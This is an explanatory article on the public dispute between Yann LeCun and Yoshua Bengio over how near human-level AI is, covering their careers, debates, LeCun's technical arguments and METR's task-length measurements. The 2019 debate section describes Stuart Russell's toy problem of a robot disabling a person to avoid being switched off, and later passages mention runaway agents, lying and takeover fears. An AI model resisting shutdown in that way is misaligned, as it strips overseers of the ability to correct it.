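# Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio on how near human-level AI and superintelligence are

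## The two researchers and the question that divides them

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind almost all current artificial intelligence (AI). They worked in the same laboratory in the 1990s and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton. They now disagree in public about how soon machines could match or exceed human intelligence. LeCun thinks that language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, lack essential parts of intelligence and that progress will come gradually. Bengio thinks that machines smarter than people may be only a few years away and that no known barrier rules this out.

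LeCun spent years as chief AI scientist at Facebook, later renamed Meta. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build a different kind of AI. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI designs.

### A shared career

LeCun first noticed Bengio in the audience of a talk at McGill University in Montreal in the late 1980s. Bengio was then a master's student, and LeCun recalled in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019) that Bengio's questions showed real thought about neural networks. LeCun later hired him at Bell Labs in New Jersey, where they and two colleagues built software that became widely used to read checks.

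A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. A learning algorithm uses examples to adjust the weights until the network produces the right outputs, so nobody has to write rules for the task. "Deep" learning means doing this with many layers. LeCun's best-known contribution is the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Bengio's best-known work is on language and is more closely related to the present dispute. In 2000 he published a neural model of language that represented each word as a long list of numbers, and his group later introduced a form of "attention", a method that became central to processing text. LeCun credits Bengio with pioneering neural language models, which LeCun now considers a poor route to general intelligence.

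Their field was unfashionable for most of this time. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award, counted them among a small group still committed to neural networks in the early 2000s (ACM, 2019). Neural networks became widely accepted after 2012, when Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a large margin.

At the time of the award, the two men sounded much alike. In *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile of the three winners in Communications of the ACM, LeCun said that the smartest AI systems had "less common sense than a house cat". Bengio said that general intelligence would require new concepts about how learning works, and that human-level AI "might take a very long time". So their later split came from reading the next few years of evidence differently, not from different training or rival schools.

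### What a language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The pieces, called tokens, average about three quarters of an English word. Given "The capital of France is", the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.9 for "Paris" and very little for anything else. During training, the algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a text, and adjusts the network's weights to raise that token's probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9. Training reduces the average error over trillions of tokens.

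The model produces text by picking one token according to its probabilities, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Researchers call such models autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input.

A network with only this training continues a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. LeCun described these two stages, prediction and then fine-tuning, to Griffiths (2023), who interviewed both men before a public debate in Toronto. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming.

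### What is supposed to arrive, and when

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in his interview with Cerf in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026).

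Even the first definition is ambiguous. Suppose two researchers both expect that software will be able to do almost any screen job by 2030, and that a robot will be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and find the leak under the sink by 2042. If one counts only screen work and the other also counts the practical understanding a plumber needs, their dates will be twelve years apart even though they expect the same events. LeCun's comparison with a house cat tests for this practical understanding. A cat can't write a sentence, but it knows a good deal about how objects move and what will happen if it jumps.

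Asking for a single date is a second source of false disagreement. Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so an honest forecast gives probabilities for a range of dates. An imaginary forecaster might put the chance at 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2038 and 85 percent by 2060, leaving 15 percent for later or never. In 2026 she could say that human-level AI "could be here in four years" or that it "probably won't be here in four years", and both statements would fit her forecast. She would sound like Bengio if an editor printed only the first, and like LeCun if the editor printed only the second.

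Bengio's own statements often have this spread, though without numbers. He told Griffiths in 2023 that finding what current systems lacked might take just a few years or decades, and asked whether society could take the chance. His argument needs only a substantial probability of early arrival. To answer it on timing, LeCun would have to show that early arrival is very unlikely, not just that its probability is below 50%.

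### Timing, route and danger

Human-level AI raises three separate questions: when it will come, what technical route will lead to it, and how dangerous it will be. Press reports tend to merge them by treating LeCun and Bengio as an optimist and a pessimist about AI in general. Even attentive listeners mix them up. The writer Karl von Wendt, who sided with Bengio, summarized the Toronto debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) and listed 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

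In 2023, the two held similar views on the route to human-level AI. LeCun told Griffiths that language models were "missing essential components" for human-level intelligence. Bengio said that they lacked "System 2", a term from psychology for slow, deliberate reasoning. They differed on how hard the missing parts would be to find and whether researchers were already close to finding them.

They disagreed most about the dangers of AI. LeCun compared AI safety to turbojet safety, an engineering problem that people solve as they build the machine. He said that asking for safe human-level AI now was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Bengio feared that people would misuse systems smarter than themselves, or lose control of them.

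An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Bengio said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because governments take so long to act, citing climate change as an example. LeCun's answers are more closely connected. He told Griffiths that autoregressive language models are "intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up did lead to human-level intelligence, the result would be unsafe too. He was calm partly because he expected developers to abandon these models for more controllable designs. By his reasoning, evidence that language models can get much closer to human-level intelligence than he expects would also be a reason to worry more.

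### The 2019 exchange

The first well-known argument between them was about the danger of AI, and Bengio took part mainly as a mediator. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (September 26, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution and does not come with intelligence. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the long discussion that followed survives in a transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

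Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to stay switched on and gain power, because both help it achieve that goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for this with a toy problem. A robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of surviving.

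LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Zador added that attacking people is risky for the robot because they may retaliate. In the toy problem, both replies amount to adding a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so pressing is worthwhile only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Russell did not deny that such a penalty would change the answer, but he argued that designers cannot work out the right objective in advance and already get it wrong. Facebook had once set its system to maximize clicks and had to change course. LeCun thought this example supported him, because the company had noticed the harm and corrected it. He thought the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful machine whose objective nobody can still modify. The toy problem cannot settle that disagreement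 because its objective is fixed from the start.

Bengio summarized each side for the other, suggesting that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. He said that he himself worried more about people using AI to concentrate power. Bengio and LeCun differed little on timing. Bengio wrote that such machines were "not for tomorrow", and LeCun wrote that without even the beginnings of a design they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

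### Bengio's change of mind and the Munk Debate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Bengio told Griffiths that these systems had changed his view of the danger of superhuman AI within a few months. He was struck that they relied on more computing power and data, not on a new scientific idea. He still thought something was missing, but he now thought researchers had found part of the solution and might soon find the rest. LeCun was not particularly surprised by the same advances, because he thought researchers had seen the important steps two or three years earlier. In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but LeCun did not.

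The two debated each other in Toronto on June 22, 2023, at the Munk Debates, a series in which the audience votes before and after. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. According to von Wendt's summary, LeCun and Mitchell differed on timing. Mitchell did not think superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, while LeCun thought it was, though important elements were still missing.

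Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, and the organizers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt's article gives the result as 61 to 39, taken from the end of the video. The organizers' later tally, which a reader copied into the article's comments, was 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Under the debate's rules, the side that gains support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

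Six days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. Three percentage points was the net change, so more people may have switched, in both directions. A change that small could also be due to who happened to answer the email. The audience did not vote on when human-level AI would come, so the result is not evidence that they preferred either man's timeline.

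### The autumn of 2026

The argument grew harsher in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that staff there and at OpenAI believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about this "at all". He blamed that year's incidents with runaway AI agents on badly designed test environments, and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded". Forlini noted that LeCun was the only one of the three Turing laureates who was not deeply concerned. Bengio's tone had sharpened too. On November 24, CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

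LeCun gave a fuller account of his position in Seoul on October 12, which the Korean reporter 박 (2026) covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said an AI takeover was science fiction because AI advances gradually and in many separate areas, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. He also said developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, a milder judgment than in 2023, when he called them "intrinsically unsafe". He added that current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In the 2019 profile, he had called machines "very, very stupid" without exception.

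## LeCun's case that language models will not reach human-level intelligence

LeCun's exceptions in Seoul for mathematics and software development follow from his view of what language models do. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that the models succeed in those two fields because much of the reasoning there consists of manipulating symbols. He thinks that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language and that people overrate any machine that speaks well. He answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether language models will lead to human-level intelligence, though he accepts that they are useful and have a market.

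In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun listed four things an intelligent system must be able to do: understand the physical world, remember things for a long time, reason, and plan. He said language models do these in a very primitive way or not at all. But in an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, published as *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" that nobody has made yet.

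LeCun gave his most specific recent estimate of timing in a lecture on April 1, 2026. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence". That puts human-level AI after spring 2031 even if all goes well. He gave no probabilities and no later date, so his statement is as consistent with expecting it in 2035 as in 2060. His reason was that for 70 years AI had always turned out harder than researchers expected. That history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it can't show how much work is left.

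His technical case rests on four arguments, and the one with a formula is the weakest.

### Accumulating errors

A language model does not go back to change the tokens it has written. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, drew all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a small part of it. If each new token has a probability *e* of leaving the correct part, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

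P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 0.01, this gives about 37 percent for 100 tokens and 0.004 percent for 1,000. So a model that chose the right token 99 times in 100 would almost never write 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, without a mistake. In the slides, LeCun calls autoregressive models "doomed" and says the problem can't be fixed "without a major redesign". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, repeats the claim that errors grow exponentially with length.

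The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent, which LeCun conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast is "a very strong assumption". A model could misread one question in ten and get every token of that answer wrong, but make no mistakes on the other nine. Its error rate per token would be 10 percent, so the formula would give it practically no chance of a correct 1,000-token answer, even though 90 percent of its answers would be perfect.

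The formula also gives every token the same risk of error, but most tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are nearly certain given the earlier ones. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer could be wrong, each with a 1 percent risk, the whole answer is right 82 percent of the time.

A third assumption is that an answer cannot recover from a wrong token. Suppose a model calculating 17 × 24 writes 398, then checks by adding 340 and 68, gets 408 and corrects itself. The formula counts this as a failure once 398 appears, even though the final answer is correct.

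If a checker catches and repairs 99 percent of errors, the effective *e* falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 90 percent of the time. The chance of a correct answer still declines exponentially with length, but it takes 10,000 tokens to fall to 37 percent, compared with 100 tokens without the checker.

The timing of the checks also matters. If a perfect checker checks only finished answers of 1,000 tokens, the original model, with *e* = 0.01, needs about 23,000 attempts on average to produce a correct one. If the checker must instead approve each passage of 100 tokens before the model continues, each passage takes about 2.7 attempts on average, and the model generates about 2,700 tokens to complete the answer. The number of tokens generated then grows in proportion to the length of the answer instead of exponentially.

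All this requires a checker that works. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun pointed out that a computer can run a program or check a proof, but more often a person has to judge the answer. A model that reviews its own work may also have the same blind spot that caused a mistake, and it will then miss far more than 1 percent of mistakes. The argument therefore depends on how much valuable work can be checked reliably and with little effort, which the formula does not address.

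LeCun has a better version of this argument that does not depend on length. When Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back toward the truth, LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80 percent of the questions people ask, but the remainder is a "very, very long tail" of prompts unlike anything in training, where the model may produce nonsense. He made the same point to Manyika two years later, adding that paying experts to write more answers becomes "ridiculously expensive". Reinforcement learning avoids that expense on problems where a computer can grade the model's attempts. For other problems, LeCun's objection holds unless the skills a model learns on gradable problems transfer to them.

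### How much a child sees

LeCun's second argument compares a model's training text with what a small child takes in through the eyes. He has presented it for years, with different figures. The 2024 column below comes from his Harvard slides. The 2026 column combines figures he gave to Gamble with figures from an interview reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

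| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text, in tokens | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Training text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 6 to 9 × 10¹³ |
| Optic nerves, in bytes per second | 20 million | 2 million |
| Visual data in 16,000 waking hours, in bytes | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Visual data divided by text | about 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

The multiplication is correct. Sixteen thousand hours over four years is 11 waking hours a day, which is reasonable for young children, and equals 57.6 million seconds. LeCun's 2024 figure for the speed of the optic nerve was less reliable. He assumed 10 bytes per second for each of two million nerve fibers, or 20 megabytes per second in total. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes that checked his claims, cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes per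 second for both. LeCun now uses 1 byte per second per fiber, which agrees with that estimate.

The correction removes most of the original argument. In his 2024 slides, LeCun claimed that a four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than a language model. By his current figures the two amounts are about equal, yet he still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still arguing at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. That may be true, but the argument now has to rest on the kind of information vision carries, because the child no longer receives much more data.

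Counting bytes is a poor way to compare text with vision. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so most of the bytes are repetition, and according to the notes that corrected LeCun's optic-nerve figure, the true information content is orders of magnitude lower. Fridman raised the same objection, saying that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may hold much more than a byte of vision.

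LeCun agreed that text is denser but thought this helped his case. A network that learns by prediction needs redundancy, because it can only learn patterns that repeat. A child, for example, sees thousands of events like a ball rolling behind a sofa and coming out the other side, which show that hidden objects continue to exist. A file of random digits has no redundancy, so a network could learn nothing from it. LeCun is right that redundant data can be good to learn from, but text has plenty of redundancy too, or next-token prediction would not have worked so well.

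LeCun and Fridman also disagreed about how much physical knowledge text contains. Fridman argued that text implies much of it. If he knocked over a mug and LeCun made fun of him, the joke would show that mugs fall and break, and a trillion such remarks might together convey how gravity works. LeCun answered that people don't need to mention what everybody already knows, so most of what babies learn never gets written down.

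People born blind receive no visual data and still develop full human intelligence, so the 10¹⁴ bytes that reach a sighted child's brain cannot be a requirement. LeCun could answer by pointing to the other senses. He told Fridman that touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision and hearing a little less, and a blind child spends years handling objects and moving among them. The example therefore counts against the claim that intelligence needs vision, but not against his broader claim that it needs contact with some environment. He added that the environment need not be physical and "could be simulated". If so, a model that writes programs, runs them and reads the results also has some contact with an environment, though a very narrow one.

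His conclusion also covers only text, but developers give their models images too. In 2024 he dismissed this as "cheating", saying that such systems use language to make up for poor vision. He expected combining vision and language to succeed eventually, but only after machines had learned, without language, how the world works.

### Planning with a world model

LeCun's most substantial argument is that an intelligent system must predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. A world model makes this possible by predicting the next state of the world from the present state and an action the system might take. In the Brown University lecture, he said almost none of the AI agents now on the market could predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

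His alternative dates from a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has six modules, which LeCun's Harvard slides summarize:

- The perception module turns sensor data into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts how that state would change after a given action.
- The cost module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is. One part of it is fixed by the designers. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate costs that lie further ahead.
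- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.
- The short-term memory stores past states with their costs, which the critic can learn from.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

To choose what to do, the actor proposes actions *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on. The world model starts from the present state *s*₀ and computes each later state from the one before it, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The actor then changes its proposal to make the following sum as small as possible:

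task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all the states along the way

The task cost measures the distance from the goal. The guardrails are terms that designers fix in advance for safety.

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 30 centimeters across a table with a vase in the way. Its world model predicts that a straight push will get the cup to its target but knock over the vase, so the task cost is 0 and the guardrail cost is, say, 100. It predicts that a curved push will leave the vase standing but stop the cup 2 centimeters short, for a total cost of 2. The robot chooses the curved push, although it has never practiced with this table or vase. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s and call the method model predictive control. They could write down the equations for a rocket, but LeCun wants a machine that learns its model by observation.

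Long plans need several levels. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top level is getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means leaving the building, which means standing up, and so on down to individual muscles. Nobody could plan the whole trip muscle by muscle, so the steps at each level have to become goals for the level below. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn these levels, so his own route to human-level AI also had a large gap, at least then.

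Does a language model really lack all this? Writing one token at a time does not prove that it does. The probability of any whole text equals a product of next-token probabilities:

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

A perfect next-token predictor could therefore reproduce the writing of even a very careful planner. A chess grandmaster also plans ahead while playing one move at a time. LeCun's stronger objection is that the network may not be able to work out the right probabilities. It does the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is, while people think longer about harder problems.

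Developers responded by letting models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before answering. A model that writes more before answering also computes more, since, as LeCun pointed out, total computation is proportional to the number of tokens. He told Gamble that this approach to reasoning was "very, very inefficient". He may be right, but inefficiency alone does not show that such a system cannot do human-level work.

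Developers also have models write many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. LeCun accepts that this is search, though a primitive form. He would prefer to search over abstract summaries of a problem instead of strings of words. In LeCun and Manyika, he called the systems that do this "no longer pure LLMs". That definition makes his claim much easier to defend but less informative about timing. Companies can add search, memory and tools to their models, and if one of these combinations reached human-level intelligence in 2029, he could still say that a pure language model had not.

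The objection about predicting consequences is strongest where mistakes are serious. An agent that writes software can run the program, read the error message and try again, so it needs little ability to predict what its code will do. Such trial and error is too dangerous with a jet engine or a patient's blood sugar, two of the uses LeCun has in mind for his company's world models.

### How JEPA learns a world model

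A machine can learn a world model by predicting video, much as a language model learns by predicting text. LeCun worked on this for over 15 years and told Gamble that he spent the first ten "essentially failing".

Video has too many possible continuations for a network to assign a probability to each one. A language model can do this for the next token because its vocabulary might contain only 100,000 tokens, but even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Researchers can instead train the network to output a single picture and penalize the squared error of every pixel, but the picture that minimizes the expected error is the average of the possible outcomes. LeCun's example is a pen balanced upright on a hand. People can predict that it will fall but not in which direction. The average of all the possible pictures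 is a faint smear on every side, which does not look like a falling pen.

JEPA, his joint-embedding predictive architecture, avoids the problem by predicting a summary of the picture. Training goes like this:

1. Take a video clip *y* and make an incomplete copy *x*. A version for video called V-JEPA hides the same region of the picture in about 16 frames in a row.
2. Run both through encoders, networks that turn each clip into a list of numbers. These lists, *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ, are the summaries.
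3. Have another network, the predictor, estimate *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ.
4. Measure the distance between the estimate and the real *s*ᵧ, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Since the encoders learn along with the predictor, they can leave out unpredictable details. In a clip of a windy street, the summary can record that the leaves are moving without giving the position of each leaf. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position of each molecule. To make a model useful for planning, researchers hide the later part of a clip and give the predictor the action that took place, such as the driver turning the steering wheel 10 degrees to the right.

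Because the encoders can leave things out, they can also learn to produce the same list of numbers for every clip. The predictor's error is then zero, but the summaries contain no information. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways to prevent it.

Contrastive methods, which LeCun was already using in 1993, train the network on pairs of different images and push their summaries apart. They work poorly when the summaries are long, because there are too many directions in which to push. A newer method called VICReg adds terms to the error. If three clips all have the two-number summary (0, 0), the summaries have collapsed, and a variance term penalizes them because neither number changes from clip to clip. Summaries of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) would avoid that penalty, but the second number only repeats the first, so a covariance term penalizes them. To keep both terms low, the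 encoders have to record several different facts about each clip.

I-JEPA, a version for still images, instead uses the learning algorithm to train only the encoder that sees the incomplete image. The other encoder's weights gradually move towards those of the trained encoder. According to the Harvard slides, researchers "don't completely understand why it works".

Some things remain uncertain even in a summary, such as which way the pen will fall. The full design therefore gives the predictor an extra input *z* for information that *x* does not contain. Training has to limit how much information *z* can hold, because otherwise the predictor could get the whole answer from *z* and learn nothing about the world.

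This is a good argument for predicting summaries of video, but a much weaker one for doing the same with text, because LeCun agrees that language is already abstract enough for a model to predict words directly. JEPA is relevant to the timing of human-level AI only if such AI needs the kind of knowledge that video contains and text lacks, which has to be tested in experiments with videos and robots. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI start-ups, expects LeCun's company, AMI Labs, to make its first public release around May 2028. It gives a 15 percent chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

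### The objection to "general" intelligence

LeCun also says that "artificial general intelligence" is a misleading term because human intelligence is not general. He argues that evolution shaped people for the tasks that kept their ancestors alive, and that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

Goldfeder and colleagues illustrate the point with chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he plays badly compared with a computer program that is not hard to write. They conclude that humans as a species are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much better than other people.

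Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected on the social network X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every environment a computer could simulate, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis calls the brain general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer).

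The paper replies that people never have enough of any of these, and that the number of possible problems is far too large. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings. If a rule decides whether a lamp is on or off for each setting, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorizing 1,024 answers. With a few dozen switches, there would be too many answers to memorize.

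Hassabis is talking about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun is talking about the tiny share of problems it can handle with the resources it has. Both can be right, and neither point helps predict when human-level AI will arrive. If human abilities cover only a small region of all possible tasks, a machine has less to match.

In a 2025 article, Dan Hendrycks, Bengio and others defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult. This is one of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. They call it inconsistent, because no adult is general, and too narrow, because it leaves out useful tasks that people cannot do.

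They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system with it could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. It is measured by how fast the system learns something new, the ability LeCun finds most lacking in current AI. He often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. In Seoul, 박 reported, he said that future robots should be able to do things nobody had trained them for. Measuring speed of learning is sensible, though the paper leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful. The new target is also higher than human-level AI as most people understand it, so a forecast for one should not be used as a forecast for the other.

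Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones, so one AI should work out how proteins fold and a different one should fold the laundry. They base this partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. But most possible problems are like the patternless lamp rules, and nobody needs to solve those. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a system can gain from learning related tasks together. Even if specialized systems do perform better, a company could connect many of them behind one interface, and the combined system could still do nearly all the cognitive work that people do.

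Hassabis shares some of LeCun's doubts about current models. Both think something is missing, but they disagree on how long researchers will need to find it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis saw a 50 percent chance of AGI within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. LeCun's only argument about timing is that AI has kept proving harder than expected for 70 years.

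## Bengio's case that superhuman AI may be only years away

Bengio gives a range rather than a single date. According to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026), he thinks AI may be able to do most human tasks within five years, but that progress could be slower if the technology hits limits nobody has seen yet. The article gave no probability for either outcome. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) were equally imprecise in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains "within the current decade or the next", that is, by the end of 2039.

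Five years from January 2026 is January 2031, and LeCun said at Brown that researchers will at best have found a good path by then. So he and Bengio disagree about the next five years, but perhaps not by much. Someone who put the chance of human-level AI by 2031 at 15 percent could accept everything Bengio said and would differ from LeCun by at most 15 percentage points.

Bengio sounds more certain about the danger than about its timing. He has warned that hyperintelligent machines could drive humanity to extinction within 10 years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, 2026). In September he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026).

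### Brains, copies and the human level

Bengio (2024) replied in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* to objections he had met in a year of debates, many of them with LeCun. He answered those who think human-level AI is impossible by arguing that brains are biological machines, so at least one kind of machine can already do everything people do, and that no known law of nature limits this to living cells.

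LeCun agrees with this argument, and it has little to do with timing. For thousands of years before anyone built an airplane, birds showed people that heavy things could fly.

Bengio and colleagues add that there is "no fundamental reason" for progress to stop at the human level, since AI already beats people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. One could object that those are narrow problems with clear answers, while language models learn from what people write and might level off near human ability. A partial reply is that models learn from far more people than any person does. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, that training on text and images already gives models more encyclopedic knowledge than any individual has. AI can also learn without human examples. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Are we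 close to an intelligence explosion?* that DeepMind's Go program became superhuman within days by playing against itself. But much valuable work has no equivalent of Go's rules for determining who won.

Another advantage of software over brains is that people can copy it. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one already has the hardware to run many copies. The copies can share what they learn, because everything a network has learned is in its weights. Suppose one copy's examples call for raising a certain weight by 0.02, and another's call for lowering it by 0.01. If both copies raise it by the average, 0.005, each learns from the other's examples. Developers already train large models this way across thousands of chips.

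Copies also share mistakes, so a thousand identical proofreaders would mostly miss the same typos. Copying multiplies a skill that already exists, so it matters more to what would happen after human-level AI arrives than to when it will arrive. The exception would be copies that do AI research. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported on a September 2026 paper about this by Bengio, Hinton and others.

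### How METR measures the length of tasks

Bengio thinks superhuman AI may be only years away because AI systems' measured abilities keep rising. The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

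To measure how long a task takes, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, adds that METR paid them extra for speed or success, and that an attempt failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of a single slow worker. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8), not five. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

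The AI then attempts each task six times, and a program grades the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, or the task length at which the probability of success is one half, and *k* determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success and 25 minutes for 80 percent. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.8. With that value, the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 98 percent of one-minute tasks and 27 percent of eight-hour tasks.

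The 50 percent success rate mostly reflects which tasks the model can do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To get the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. For any two models,

doubling time = months between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

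GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase in 72 months, or one doubling every 6.8 months. METR fitted a line to all the leading models and found a doubling time of about seven months.

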